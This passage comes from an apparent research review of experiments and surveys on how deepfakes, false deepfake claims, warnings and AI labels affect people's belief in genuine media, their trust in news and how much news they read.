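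| Video was manipulated, Connecticut politician (1–7) | 4.12 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the media, Texas politician (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.15 |
| Trust in the media, Connecticut politician (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The lie raised leadership ratings by an average of 1.22 points, about one standard deviation. That is roughly ten times lying's advantage over an apology in the American Study 3, although the Americans rated their support for a politician rather than his leadership ability.

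The lie also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated. After reading it, they were on average "undecided" (4 on the scale) about the Connecticut video and leaning towards "manipulated" for the Texas one. The average for the Texas video was close to "undecided" even after an apology in which the politician in effect admitted that the footage was real. The researchers had given participants a definition of deepfakes just before asking, which may have caused some of the suspicion.

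The differences in media trust were small enough to be due to chance. But with 182 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a drop the size of the one in Study 3. Participants who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and existing distrust could have made them suspicious of the video.

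### Why the two sets of video results differ

The most important difference between the studies is the comparison each used for the lie. Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, and never tested an apology after a video. Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology and did not test silence. A clip of slurred speech leaves room for innocent explanations, such as illness or exhaustion, and an apology removes them. If a politician who said nothing would have scored 3.6 for leadership, about half of the 1.22-point gap would come from the lie raising the score and half from the apology lowering it. The real figure for a silent politician is unknown. The effect on belief has the same problem, since an apology tells people that the video is genuine.

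Another of the German results suggests that much of the gap came from the apology. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that participants' belief that the video was manipulated accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22 points, or about a sixth. The estimate is rough because it assumes that doubting the video makes people rate the politician more highly, when some may have doubted the video because they already thought well of the politician. But if it is approximately right, most of the liar's advantage did not come from people believing the lie.

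Apologies do not always hurt, however. In the American experiments, pleading uncertainty gained 0.17 standard deviations over silence but only 0.10 over an apology, so apologising may have been slightly better than saying nothing. The comparison is loose because the figures come from separate surveys. Still, the kind of scandal plausibly matters. The American participants had already read the offensive remark word for word, so a politician who apologised for it conceded little and might have repaired some of the harm, whereas a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the behaviour that makes him look unfit to lead.

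Familiarity may also explain part of the difference. Grohmann and colleagues point out that participants found half of the American videos at least somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe information more readily when they have seen it before. The Germans knew neither the politicians nor the incidents, so they had only the clip and the statement to go on. They also had no party loyalty to defend and no vote to cast. A voter watching a new video of her own mayor would fall between the two groups, because she would not have seen the footage before but would already have opinions about him.

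The date could also matter, because AI tools that anyone could use to generate images, voices and text became widespread between the last American experiment, in November 2022, and the German one, in early 2024. A claim that a recording was a deepfake might have sounded far-fetched in 2021 but reasonable by 2024, and it might sound even more reasonable today. The share of Americans who had heard of deepfakes rose between Studies 1 and 4, which fits this explanation. The German experiment cannot confirm it, however, because it differed from the American ones in many other ways, including its participants, who were younger and mostly students, while the American samples roughly matched the US adult population.

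The two sets of results are compatible. Denying a genuine video may help an American politician a great deal when the only alternative is to confess, even if it does little when they could have stayed silent. An experiment that compared denial, silence and confession, using unfamiliar footage and voters from the politician's own country, would show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

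### When a fact-checker tells the lie

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested how 788 Dutch adults responded to false claims about a genuine video. The video showed Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, promoting the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. The false claims came from fabricated fact-checks, not from a politician denying a scandal. Some participants read a fact-check that called the video a deepfake, and others read one that said only that it contained inaccurate claims.

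Both false fact-checks made the video seem less credible to participants, by about the same amount. But participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, so an accusation may cast doubt on a recording without being very convincing itself. Three days later, participants who had read either fact-check still rated the video as less credible than those who had read neither did. Schiff and colleagues questioned people only once, as did Grohmann and colleagues, so the Dutch experiment is better evidence that such doubt can last beyond the survey.

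The results were noisy, though. Three groups had seen only the video when they took the first survey, yet two of them differed significantly from each other. The group that read the deepfake accusation scored significantly lower than only two of the three.

Neither accusation changed support for the Green Deal. In the first survey, the accusations lowered the video's credibility most among people who considered climate change urgent, the reverse of what Hameleers and Marquart had predicted. If participants had only wanted an excuse to dismiss a message they disliked, those who cared least about the climate should have been the readiest to call the video fake. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who care about an issue are keener to be accurate about it and so take corrections more seriously. If so, the participants who doubted the video most weren't apathetic about the truth,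 but were misled by a false fact-check while trying to be accurate.

### Accepting a denial is different from giving up

A voter who accepts the mayor's denial wrongly believes the video is a deepfake because she trusted him too much, but she still cares whether he took the money. She might check the next video carefully, and she might be furious if the builder later confessed. A liar's dividend therefore does not by itself show that anyone has given up on the truth. A politician could benefit greatly from a false denial even if the voters who believed it were all trying hard to find out what happened.

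People may also call a recording fake out of loyalty. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), an observational study of social media in Sudan, examined reactions to an AI-generated voice recording in which General al-Burhan, the head of the army, appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most people distrusted it, mainly because it clashed with their political views. They were right to reject it, but the same reasons would have led them to reject a genuine recording. This shows poor discernment rather than apathy, since they cared a good deal about what others believed.

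In Study 2, participants who said the uncertainty denial had increased their support for the politician were more confident than others that they could detect fake news, and also more worried about it. If accepting a denial were a kind of giving up, they should instead feel unable to tell real news from fake. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the confidence may be a sign of gullibility. The evidence is scant and consists of correlations between self-reports, but it fits overconfidence better than learned helplessness.

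The same study also asked participants whether "it's hard to know what's true these days", which sounds closer to apathy. Among those who had read the uncertainty denial, 81% of those who believed it agreed, but so did 74% of those who did not. Most of the people who rejected the politician's excuse shared his view that the truth is hard to know, but still reached a conclusion about him. The denial used almost the same words as the question, so some participants may only have been repeating what they had just read.

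The experiments recorded what people did, rather than what they said, only once. At the end of Study 2, Schiff and colleagues told participants about the deception and offered links to advice on spotting fake news and deepfakes, and fewer than 2% clicked. The low rate may not reflect apathy, because participants had just finished a survey about politicians who no longer held office, and most people do not do extra reading at the end of a survey. The researchers report only the overall figure. If people who had read a denial had clicked less often than people who had seen the politician stay silent, that would be some evidence that the denial itself discouraged them from looking.

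## Experiments on whether fakes and warnings spread doubt to true content

A politician who calls a recording fake casts doubt on that recording. The larger fear is that people who have heard about deepfakes, or have fallen for one, will disbelieve genuine news that nobody has disputed. Experiments give this fear some support, but the extra doubt is usually small, and people rarely get better at telling true from false.

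### A two-minute film about AI

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, ran one of the few tests that measured discernment (d′) and response bias (c) separately. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute film showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news article, with a photorealistic picture, reporting that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. The second watched a similar film in which the same tools produced a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Neither film gave advice on spotting AI-generated material.

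Everyone then looked at eight news items, each a headline with an image, and said whether the event had ever occurred. Four items were genuine, and the other four were false items the researchers had made with AI tools. Tulin and colleagues report c with the opposite sign from the formula given earlier. The table reverses their sign, so a positive value again means a leaning towards "false".

| | No film | Art film | Political film |
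|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment, d′ | 0.12 | about 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Response bias, c | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.22 |

The paper reports the art group's discernment as 0.52. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.38, with a midpoint of about 0.2.

The films made no detectable difference to discernment, which was very poor in every group. The average d′ across the whole sample was 0.15, and an unbiased person with that score would get about 53% of the items right. Participants had so little ability to begin with that they could hardly have become worse, so the experiment mainly tested whether the films helped. With only four items of each kind, d′ is a crude measure for any one person, since recognising all four genuine items instead of three raises it by about 1.65. The group averages rule out a large improvement, but not a gain or loss of about 0.2.

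The political film did make people more suspicious. Their odds of calling an item false were 16% higher than those of people who had watched nothing, and the increase was about the same for genuine and fake items. Because verdicts were close to evenly split, this is a rise of three or four percentage points, or one extra "false" verdict for every three or four participants.

Even this result is less secure than it looks. When the researchers compared participants' bias scores, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The significant result came from an analysis that counted some 7,000 answers separately, although each person had given eight. A suspicious person's answers tend to be alike, so counting them separately usually makes a finding look more certain than it is.

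The experiment also can't show whether a warning about political fakes spreads more doubt than a cheerful demonstration of the same software. The art group's odds of saying "false" were 11% higher than those of the group that watched nothing and slightly lower than those of the political group, but either difference could be due to chance.

When asked what they thought of the film, most people who had seen the political one said it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore", while most of the art group were unworried. The two groups then judged eight news items in almost the same way, even though the political group's remarks sounded like epistemic apathy.

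Participants who were not already familiar with generative AI had 33% higher odds of calling an item false than those who were, about twice the effect of the political film. This is a correlation, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but it does not fit a simple account in which people doubt more as they learn more about AI.

### A warning above the video

An earlier pair of American experiments, run in 2020 and reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022), produced much larger effects. The researchers put a notice above a political video for half of the participants. It began with "WARNING" and said that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

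In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the promise might well have surprised them.

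Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.50 points for the deepfake of the actor and by 0.73 points for the real recording of the same speech. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but a warning that improved discernment would have raised the rating more for the deepfake. For the Romney clip, the increase was 0.26 points.

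| "This video is a deepfake" | Fake actor video, no warning | Fake actor video, warning | Real Romney video, no warning | Real Romney video, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |

With the Romney video, the warning left fewer people undecided (at the midpoint of the scale), and more people reached the wrong conclusion. Participants who had seen the warning also learned less about Romney. When asked later whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, they were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that he had.

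Ternovski and colleagues point out that the notice never said the video below it was fake. But people normally assume that a notice refers to what it is attached to, so a viewer who sees "WARNING" above a clip may reasonably infer that somebody had a reason to put it there. In the Canadian experiment, the film came before the news items and had no obvious connection with them. The odds of a "false" verdict rose by 16% in that experiment, whereas the odds of calling the Romney video a deepfake rose by about two-thirds. The questions and the years differed, so the comparison is rough, but placement probably explains much of the gap. If so, a news programme about deepfakes should do less damage to belief in genuine videos than the same words attached to each video.

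### Finding out that you fell for a fake

Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, examined what happens to people who learn that a deepfake has just deceived them. Their 951 German participants heard a recording, watched a video or watched a 360-degree video, which was either authentic or a deepfake. Both before and after revealing that the deepfakes were fake, the researchers asked how credible participants found audio-visual media in general and how able they felt to tell real media from fake.

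After the reveal, people who had seen or heard a deepfake rated media as less credible, whichever format they had been given, while those who had received authentic material did not change their ratings. Self-efficacy, however, fell even among people who had received authentic material.

This is the closest that laboratory work on deepfakes has come to learned helplessness. A person fails at a task, is told so, and then feels less able to do the task in general. Abramson and colleagues thought this kind of generalization, here from one mistake to "I can't tell what's real online", would make helplessness spread. The failure could also easily happen outside a laboratory, unlike failure at an insoluble puzzle about patterns on cards.

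This interpretation does not easily explain the results for participants who saw authentic media, because they had not failed at anything. Taking part in a study about deepfakes may have reminded them how convincing fakes can be. If so, talk about deepfakes may lower people's confidence even when nobody has deceived them, as Hiroto's experiment with noise suggested it might.

This result does not establish helplessness, for two reasons. The dogs and students in the helplessness experiments failed repeatedly, whereas the German participants fell for a single fake, which they could put down to bad luck. There is also no record of what the participants did next. People who feel less able to spot fakes might stop trying, or they might stop trusting their eyes and start looking for the original source.

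Lower confidence might also have been more accurate. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, cite an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which viewers could not tell deepfakes from real videos better than chance, but overestimated their ability to do so. For people who overestimate themselves in this way, a fall in self-efficacy corrects a mistake. It would become a problem if it also discouraged them from using effective checks that don't rely on spotting fakes by eye, such as a reverse image search.

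A proper test could copy the design of the dog experiments. One group would judge whether videos were real and get accurate feedback, so looking harder would improve their results. Each person in a second group would get the same sequence of "right" and "wrong" as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own answers. Both groups would then judge new videos that a simple check could show to be real or fake, and the researchers would record who ran the check and how long they spent on it. If the second group checked less, their lack of control over the feedback would be the cause.

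### Does watching a fake lower trust?

The first experiment on how deepfakes deceive people also examined trust. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Each participant saw a four-second clip, a 26-second clip or the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the words. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the deepfake.

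| | 4-second clip | 26-second clip | Full video with reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed Obama had said it | 14.9% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| Didn't know | 35.1% | 36.9% | 27.5% |

The short clips deceived no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure. People who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may reduce trust by creating uncertainty.

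The estimated reduction in trust was tiny. The short clips increased the share of unsure people by about 8.5 percentage points, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point trust scale. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.015 points. The rest of the clips' effect on trust was slightly positive and could have been chance, so overall, people who saw a deceptive clip trusted the news about as much as people who saw the full video. Because every group saw a deepfake, the experiment can't show whether the clips made people less certain or Peele's explanation made them more certain.

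A fake can also lower trust because people believe it. In June 2023, for *False failures, real distrust* (2025), Ahmed, Masood and colleagues showed some participants in the United States and Singapore an AI-generated image of a collapsed local bridge, then asked all participants whether they trusted the government to do the right thing. Among the 303 Americans, distrust averaged 3.48 out of 5 after the image and 3.19 without it, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance. Among the 310 Singaporeans there was no difference. The comparison group saw no image, so a genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge might have had the same effect on the Americans. People who believe a bridge has collapsed can lose trust in the government without doubting the evidence they saw.

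Two American experiments in autumn 2020, with 5,724 respondents, found political deepfakes no more deceptive than other fake news, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The deepfakes made people think less of the targeted politician, but so did other forms of fake news and traditional attack ads. Respondents were also more likely to doubt a scandal that embarrassed their own party, regardless of the evidence for it.

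Doubting a video also does not always protect people from being misled by it. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed each of 802 Austrians one of four videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was authentic, one was authentic but had a misleading caption, one was crudely edited, and one was a deepfake. Participants rated the edited video and the deepfake low in credibility, but both still left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also damaged their view of her. This is a reason for caution about the many experiments that measure only credibility, since people can say they distrust a video and still absorb what it claims.

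### Fact-checks, advice and labels

Measures unrelated to deepfakes can also spread doubt. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested common measures against misinformation on about 2,000 people each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On an imitation of Facebook, participants saw two posts containing fact-checks, advice on judging news, or news reports about misinformation. The researchers tested each measure in its usual form and in a form meant to cause less doubt. Participants then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale. The results below compare Americans who saw these posts with Americans who saw none of them.

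| Posts | Change in belief in false claims | Change in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks naming who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks concentrating on the claim | −0.37 | not significant |
| Advice on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | not significant |
| Advice on spotting biased news | not significant | −0.10 |
| News reports about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

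Only the fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. The reports about misinformation lowered belief in both, and in Poland the ordinary version of these reports narrowed the gap. In Hong Kong nothing had a significant effect, perhaps because the participants there were younger. General trust in institutions changed little in all three countries.

The new versions worked no better than the old ones. Telling people that misinformation is rare did not stop them from doubting true claims. But this was not a strong test, because more than a third of the American participants failed a question checking that they had noticed what was distinctive about their posts.

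Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, and every effect had disappeared, both the useful disbelief in false claims and the unwanted disbelief in true ones. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that one warning leaves people permanently cynical. It is weaker evidence about people who see such warnings every week. Tulin and colleagues also tested a single exposure, and they name this as a limitation of their study.

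People see labels repeatedly because they appear on the content itself. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested them on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. It arose because people assumed that AI had written the whole thing without human supervision. That assumption will often be wrong, for instance when a journalist has used AI to shorten a headline.

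However, an experiment with 1,601 Americans found that messages labeled as AI-generated were as persuasive as messages without the label (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). The two results can both be right, because readers have to take a factual headline on trust, so it matters to them who wrote it, but they can judge an argument for themselves.

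AI labels on scientific content may have a worse effect than general doubt. The Debrief, an online news outlet, reported on research in which an association with AI made correct science content less credible and misinformation more credible. Even participants with a low opinion of AI found the misinformation somewhat more credible. Such an effect would reduce people's discernment between true and false content. Most experiments on labels and warnings, however, have found that belief falls for both.

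### The cost of constant suspicion

People may lean towards disbelief before anyone warns them. Tulin and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. In signal detection terms, they lean towards answering "false". The size of this leaning depends partly on the items, because people will look too suspicious if researchers choose outlandish falsehoods and surprising truths. In Köbis and colleagues' experiment, viewers leaned the other way, mistaking deepfakes for real videos more often than real videos for deepfakes.

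Where it exists, the leaning is costly, because most of the news that people ordinarily see is accurate. Hoes and colleagues argue that any increase in scepticism may therefore do more harm than a reduction in false beliefs does good. Their own figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that believing a false claim and doubting a true one are equally bad. Reports about misinformation lowered Americans' belief in false claims by 0.142 points and their belief in true claims by 0.125. If a share p of the claims people meet are false, the reports do more good than harm only when

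0.142 × p > 0.125 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above 47%. For fact-checks that name who made the claim, the threshold is 23%. On this measure, a person whose feed is 5% false would be better off with neither, though she might still want a fact-check on a claim that could hurt her. Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself had no significant negative effect, so the calculation may not matter for them.

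Warnings about disinformation can affect people's policy views as well as their judgments of what is true. In another preregistered experiment, Americans who read an article stressing the dangers of disinformation thought it more dangerous and became somewhat more willing to support heavy restrictions on it. An article that also explained the limits of disinformation's demonstrated effects made readers less worried and did not increase their support for such restrictions. Hoes and colleagues' reassuring posts did not reduce doubt about true claims, so balanced reporting may be better at calming fears about misinformation than at restoring belief in accurate news.

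Suspicion also has benefits if it leads people to check what they see. Tulin and colleagues note that some scepticism comes from wanting to be accurate, and cite research linking that kind to reading fact-checks. The calculation above leaves out this benefit because people in these experiments had to judge each item without being able to check it.

### Whether anyone measured effort

Reviews of deepfake research confirm that little is known about what people do after their doubts have been raised. Ching and colleagues found 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour that had appeared by April 2024. They judged the results inconclusive and many of the methods poor, often because the researchers had not compared deepfakes with ordinary misinformation. They concluded that speculation about the harms had "far outpaced" the experiments.

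*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries. Deepfakes provoked emotional reactions, and their effects on credibility and willingness to share depended on how much people knew about judging media. These three were the only outcomes analysed, and a person's decision not to share a video doesn't show whether they checked it, doubted it or lost interest.

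None of the experiments on fakes, warnings and labels described above measured effort or information-seeking as a main outcome. The closest experiment in Ching and colleagues' review is a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues asked people whether they intended to verify a political deepfake.

Only Vaccari and Chadwick report asking people whether they had looked anything up, which they did to check the quality of the responses. Of their 2,005 participants, 35 (1.7%) said they had done some research after watching the video. They do not report how many of the 35 had seen each version or how many had answered "don't know".

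## What people say and what they do: surveys and a newspaper field experiment

People worry more about fake news and trust the news less than they did a year earlier, but they are no more likely to say they avoid the news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The report draws on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories.

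| Average across countries | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about what is real and what is fake in online news | 62% | up 4 points in a year |
| Trust the news most of the time | 37% | down 3 points in a year |
| Sometimes or often avoid the news | 42% | flat over the year |
| Are very or extremely interested in the news | 46% | down 13 points since 2021 |

A rise in worry about what is real and what is fake is, if anything, a sign against apathy, because people who worry still care about the difference. Avoiding the news is a little closer to apathy, but the survey question is "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?", and people might say yes because the news depresses them, because it bores them or because they no longer believe it. In Norway, worry about fake news rose by 7 points and avoidance by 9. The Reuters Institute's explanation is that the crisis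 over Greenland escalated during polling, while Norwegian media were covering two royal scandals at great length, so the two rises may not show that worry about fakes leads people to avoid the news.

The fall in interest is larger. Since 2021, the share of people who typically follow the news only once a week and have little or no interest in it has risen from 16% to 25%. Some of them may have given up on finding out what is true. But the comparison starts during the pandemic, when people needed the news to keep up with lockdown rules, and more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

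Part of the fall in trust probably comes from a change in where people get their news. Only 22% trust news on social media and 20% trust answers from AI chatbots, and people are moving towards both. A woman who trusts her local paper as much as ever, but now gets most of her news from TikTok, can truthfully say she trusts the news less. The figures for individual outlets support this explanation, because in the five countries where trust in news fell the most, it fell much further than trust in any single news brand. If people still distinguish between good and bad sources, their lower trust in the news is not generalized doubt.

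They still use the sources they distrust, and the Reuters Institute concludes that convenience outweighs their worries. About 12% of people now get news only from social media and video networks, twice the share in 2020. The institute thinks many of them are in effect withdrawing from news and seeing it only when they are online for something else. Some of this may be apathy, but the survey doesn't show whether they are apathetic or just prefer to spend their time in other ways.

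### Confidence in spotting AI content

The theories of learned helplessness and self-efficacy predict that many people would stop trying to tell real content from fake if they thought they could not do it. Survey results differ on whether people think this. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found in 2025 that most Americans thought it important to be able to tell AI content from human content, but few felt confident that they could (76% and 12%, according to Search Engine Journal). In the same year, the polling firm Verasight published *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* and then *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*. A CNET survey of American social media users, described in *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026), found a level of confidence between Pew's and Verasight's.

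| Survey | What people judged their ability to recognise | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | AI-made pictures, videos or text | 12% |
| CNET, 2026 | Content that AI created or altered | 44% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | AI-generated text, images or video | 57% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | AI-generated videos | 71% |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how pollsters count lukewarm answers, so nearly the same answers could be used to describe Americans as helpless or overconfident. The 57% in Verasight's summer poll combines 41% who were "somewhat confident" with 16% who were "very confident", and the second figure is close to Pew's 12%. The 71% in the November poll includes 26% who were only "somewhat" confident.

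Other polls are more consistent with overconfidence. The Nation (2026) reported that a majority of Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could identify AI-generated images and videos. Another Pew Research Center report found that Americans trusted themselves much more than other people to check whether news is accurate. Abramson and colleagues' theory distinguished people who think they alone are failing from people who think everyone is. Many Americans apparently belong to neither group, because they think everyone else is failing but they aren't.

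Confidence is also rising in Russia. In the pollster VCIOM's survey of internet users for *The Ninth Wave of Deepfakes* (2026, in Russian), 63% thought they could spot a deepfake, 15 points more than in 2025. VCIOM presents this as a sign that Russians have become better at recognising fakes, but it asked only whether they thought they could. In a different survey, reported in Tatar-inform's *Almost Half of Russians Cannot Tell AI Content from Reality* (2026, in Russian), 46% said they could not distinguish genuine images, audio and video from AI-generated material.

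*46% of Russians Have Stopped Believing Video Content on the Internet* (2026, in Russian), a news item from the agency APN, also reports on VCIOM's survey. According to its text, 46% no longer believe what they see online, but only 28% are ready to use social networks and messaging apps less. The headline's claim is narrower because it covers only video, and a person can stop believing online videos but still believe the articles she reads there. In either version, the 46% measures doubt. At least some of the doubters must think they can still tell true from false, because 63% of the same sample felt able to spot a deepfake and the two groups add up to more than 100%.

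The 28% figure is even weaker evidence about apathy. Someone who plans to spend less time on social media might be giving up on the news or switching to a better source. It's also unclear why others plan to carry on, since they might have stopped caring whether the videos are real or might just need a messaging app to talk to their mothers.

### What people say they do about fakes

In the CNET survey, 72% of social media users said they took steps to find out whether images or videos were genuine. The most common step was looking for visual clues, such as odd shadows or distorted hands (60%), which experiments suggest is a poor method. Only 25% said they searched for the image or video elsewhere, and 5% said they used a detection tool.

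Another 25% said they did nothing. They might be apathetic, but they might equally include people who believe whatever they see and people who rarely see anything worth checking. Asking them why they did nothing would have been more useful than asking another question about trust.

Pew has also asked Americans about news in general. NewsBusters' *Fact-Check the News You're Getting, Question Major Media Reports, Americans Agree* (2026) reports that 82% said they did their own research to check the news at least sometimes, and 66% called such research extremely or very important. Half said they did not need to follow the news to stay informed. People probably exaggerate how often they check, since checking sounds responsible. Hardly anyone in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment said they had looked anything up, but someone who sometimes checks the news might not have stopped to check one strange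 clip in the middle of a survey.

The Reuters Institute asked people what they would usually do when they wanted to check something important in online news that they suspected was false. The results appear in *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, a chapter of its 2025 report. The most common answer, chosen by 38%, was to turn to "a news source I trust", according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Because the question assumed that people wanted to check, the answers don't measure how many no longer bother. The Reuters Institute also found that all generations still valued trusted brands with a record of accuracy, even if they used them less than before.

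### Does suspicion make people read less news?

A survey may find that people who report seeing more fakes are more cynical or follow the news less, but it cannot show that the fakes are the cause. Cynical people may be quicker to judge something fake. A bitter election may produce both more fakes and more cynicism. People who spend all day on social media may see more fakes and have less time for newspapers.

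Another problem is that people don't know how many deepfakes they have seen. A larger sample or more control questions would not solve this. In VCIOM's survey, 55% said they had come across one and another 18% thought they might have done so without recognising it. People also mistake genuine pictures for fakes. In a British experiment, 47% of people who had just seen a real news photograph without a credit said that AI had generated it. Someone who often makes this mistake will report seeing many fakes, so her reported exposure partly measures the doubt that researchers want to explain.

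In *It's All Fake News!* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 637 participants, Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues found that perceiving misinformation in traditional and social media news lowered people's intentions to get news from traditional, social or AI sources. Political ideology and trust in the media made no significant difference. If people act on such intentions, suspicion of one kind of source could drive them away from news altogether, which would look much more like apathy. But people can state an intention without acting on it. Researchers also can randomly assign what participants read about misinformation but not how much misinformation they then perceive, so part of any link between perceptions and intentions may still reflect existing differences between participants.

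*How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports a more selective response. Most news coverage of misinformation blames social media, and in two experiments, reading such coverage made people trust news on social media less but print news more, apparently because they came to value the traditional norms of journalism more highly. These readers shifted their trust from one source to another rather than losing it.

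### A quiz for newspaper readers

The best evidence on what people do comes from a German experiment that reminded some newspaper readers how hard it is to recognise AI-generated pictures and then tracked what they read. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. They worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which employs one of the researchers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers.

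The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated picture, and asked whether the left one, the right one, both or neither was AI-generated. The control quiz showed three pairs of real pictures and asked which countries they came from. Participants spent about four minutes on either quiz. They answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88% of the questions about countries. Guessing at random among the four answers would have given 25%. More than a third of the people who took the AI quiz got every question wrong, and about 2% got every question right.

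The AI quiz was rather like the insoluble puzzles that Hiroto and Seligman gave students, who also failed three times before moving on to something else. If failing to recognise fakes made people give up, the readers who took the quiz should have lost interest in the news.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz, compared with the control quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation (0–6) | +0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations |
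| Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung (maximum 3) | −0.02 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations |
| Average trust in six outlets and platforms (maximum 3) | −0.04 points, or about 0.09 standard deviations |
| Willingness to pay | No significant change |
| Visits to the paper's site over three days | +2.5% |
| Still subscribed after five months | +1.1 percentage points |

The quiz made participants more worried and slightly less trusting, but they read more. Concern rose even though it already averaged 5.6 out of 6. The question had encouraged high scores, since it began with the statement that "it is easy and deceptively realistic to create and spread disinformation".

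The August 2025 summary by Campante and colleagues reports that trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations, whereas the July 2026 presentation of the same research reports 0.05. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Trust in any single outlet fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations. The larger figure is for the average of each person's ratings of Süddeutsche Zeitung, the public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok. Averaging several ratings reduces the differences between people, so a similar shift in points amounts to more standard deviations. Either way, the fall is tiny. For Süddeutsche Zeitung, it is equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one point.

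The increase in reading was also small. Participants had been visiting the site between four and five times a day, and the AI quiz added about 0.11 visits a day per person for the first three days, or roughly one extra visit for every three people over those three days. The margin of error for this increase runs from about 0.3% to 4.6%. By the third week, the effect was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

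Cancellations fell from about 4% to 3% over five months, a reduction of nearly a third, but in a sample of 6,158 that is only some 35 people who would otherwise have left. The gap was not significant after two months and then widened. This is odd if the quiz worked by making readers worry, because a later survey found no sign that the worry lasted. Perhaps some readers decided in the first weeks that the paper was worth keeping and did not reconsider, though their stated willingness to pay had not changed.

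The results for people who found their quiz hard are particularly relevant to learned helplessness. Among them, the AI quiz raised concern by 0.31 points and daily visits by 0.12. Among those who found their quiz easier, it raised concern by only 0.08 points and had no significant effect on visits. Feeling unable to tell real pictures from fake was therefore associated with more reading, not less. Campante and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign how hard people found the questions, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But frustration with a difficult quiz does not seem to explain the result, since people who struggled with the control quiz did not read more than those who found it easy.

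### Why readers might trust a paper less and use it more

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain why lower trust came with more reading. In the model, readers want accurate information, but every source gives them a noisy version of the truth. The variance of the noise measures how widely a source's reports scatter around the facts, and readers want a source less when its variance is larger. AI-generated fakes add an amount Δ to the variance of ordinary sources. They add only αΔ to the variance of a trustworthy outlet, where α is between 0 and 1, because it can check its pictures.

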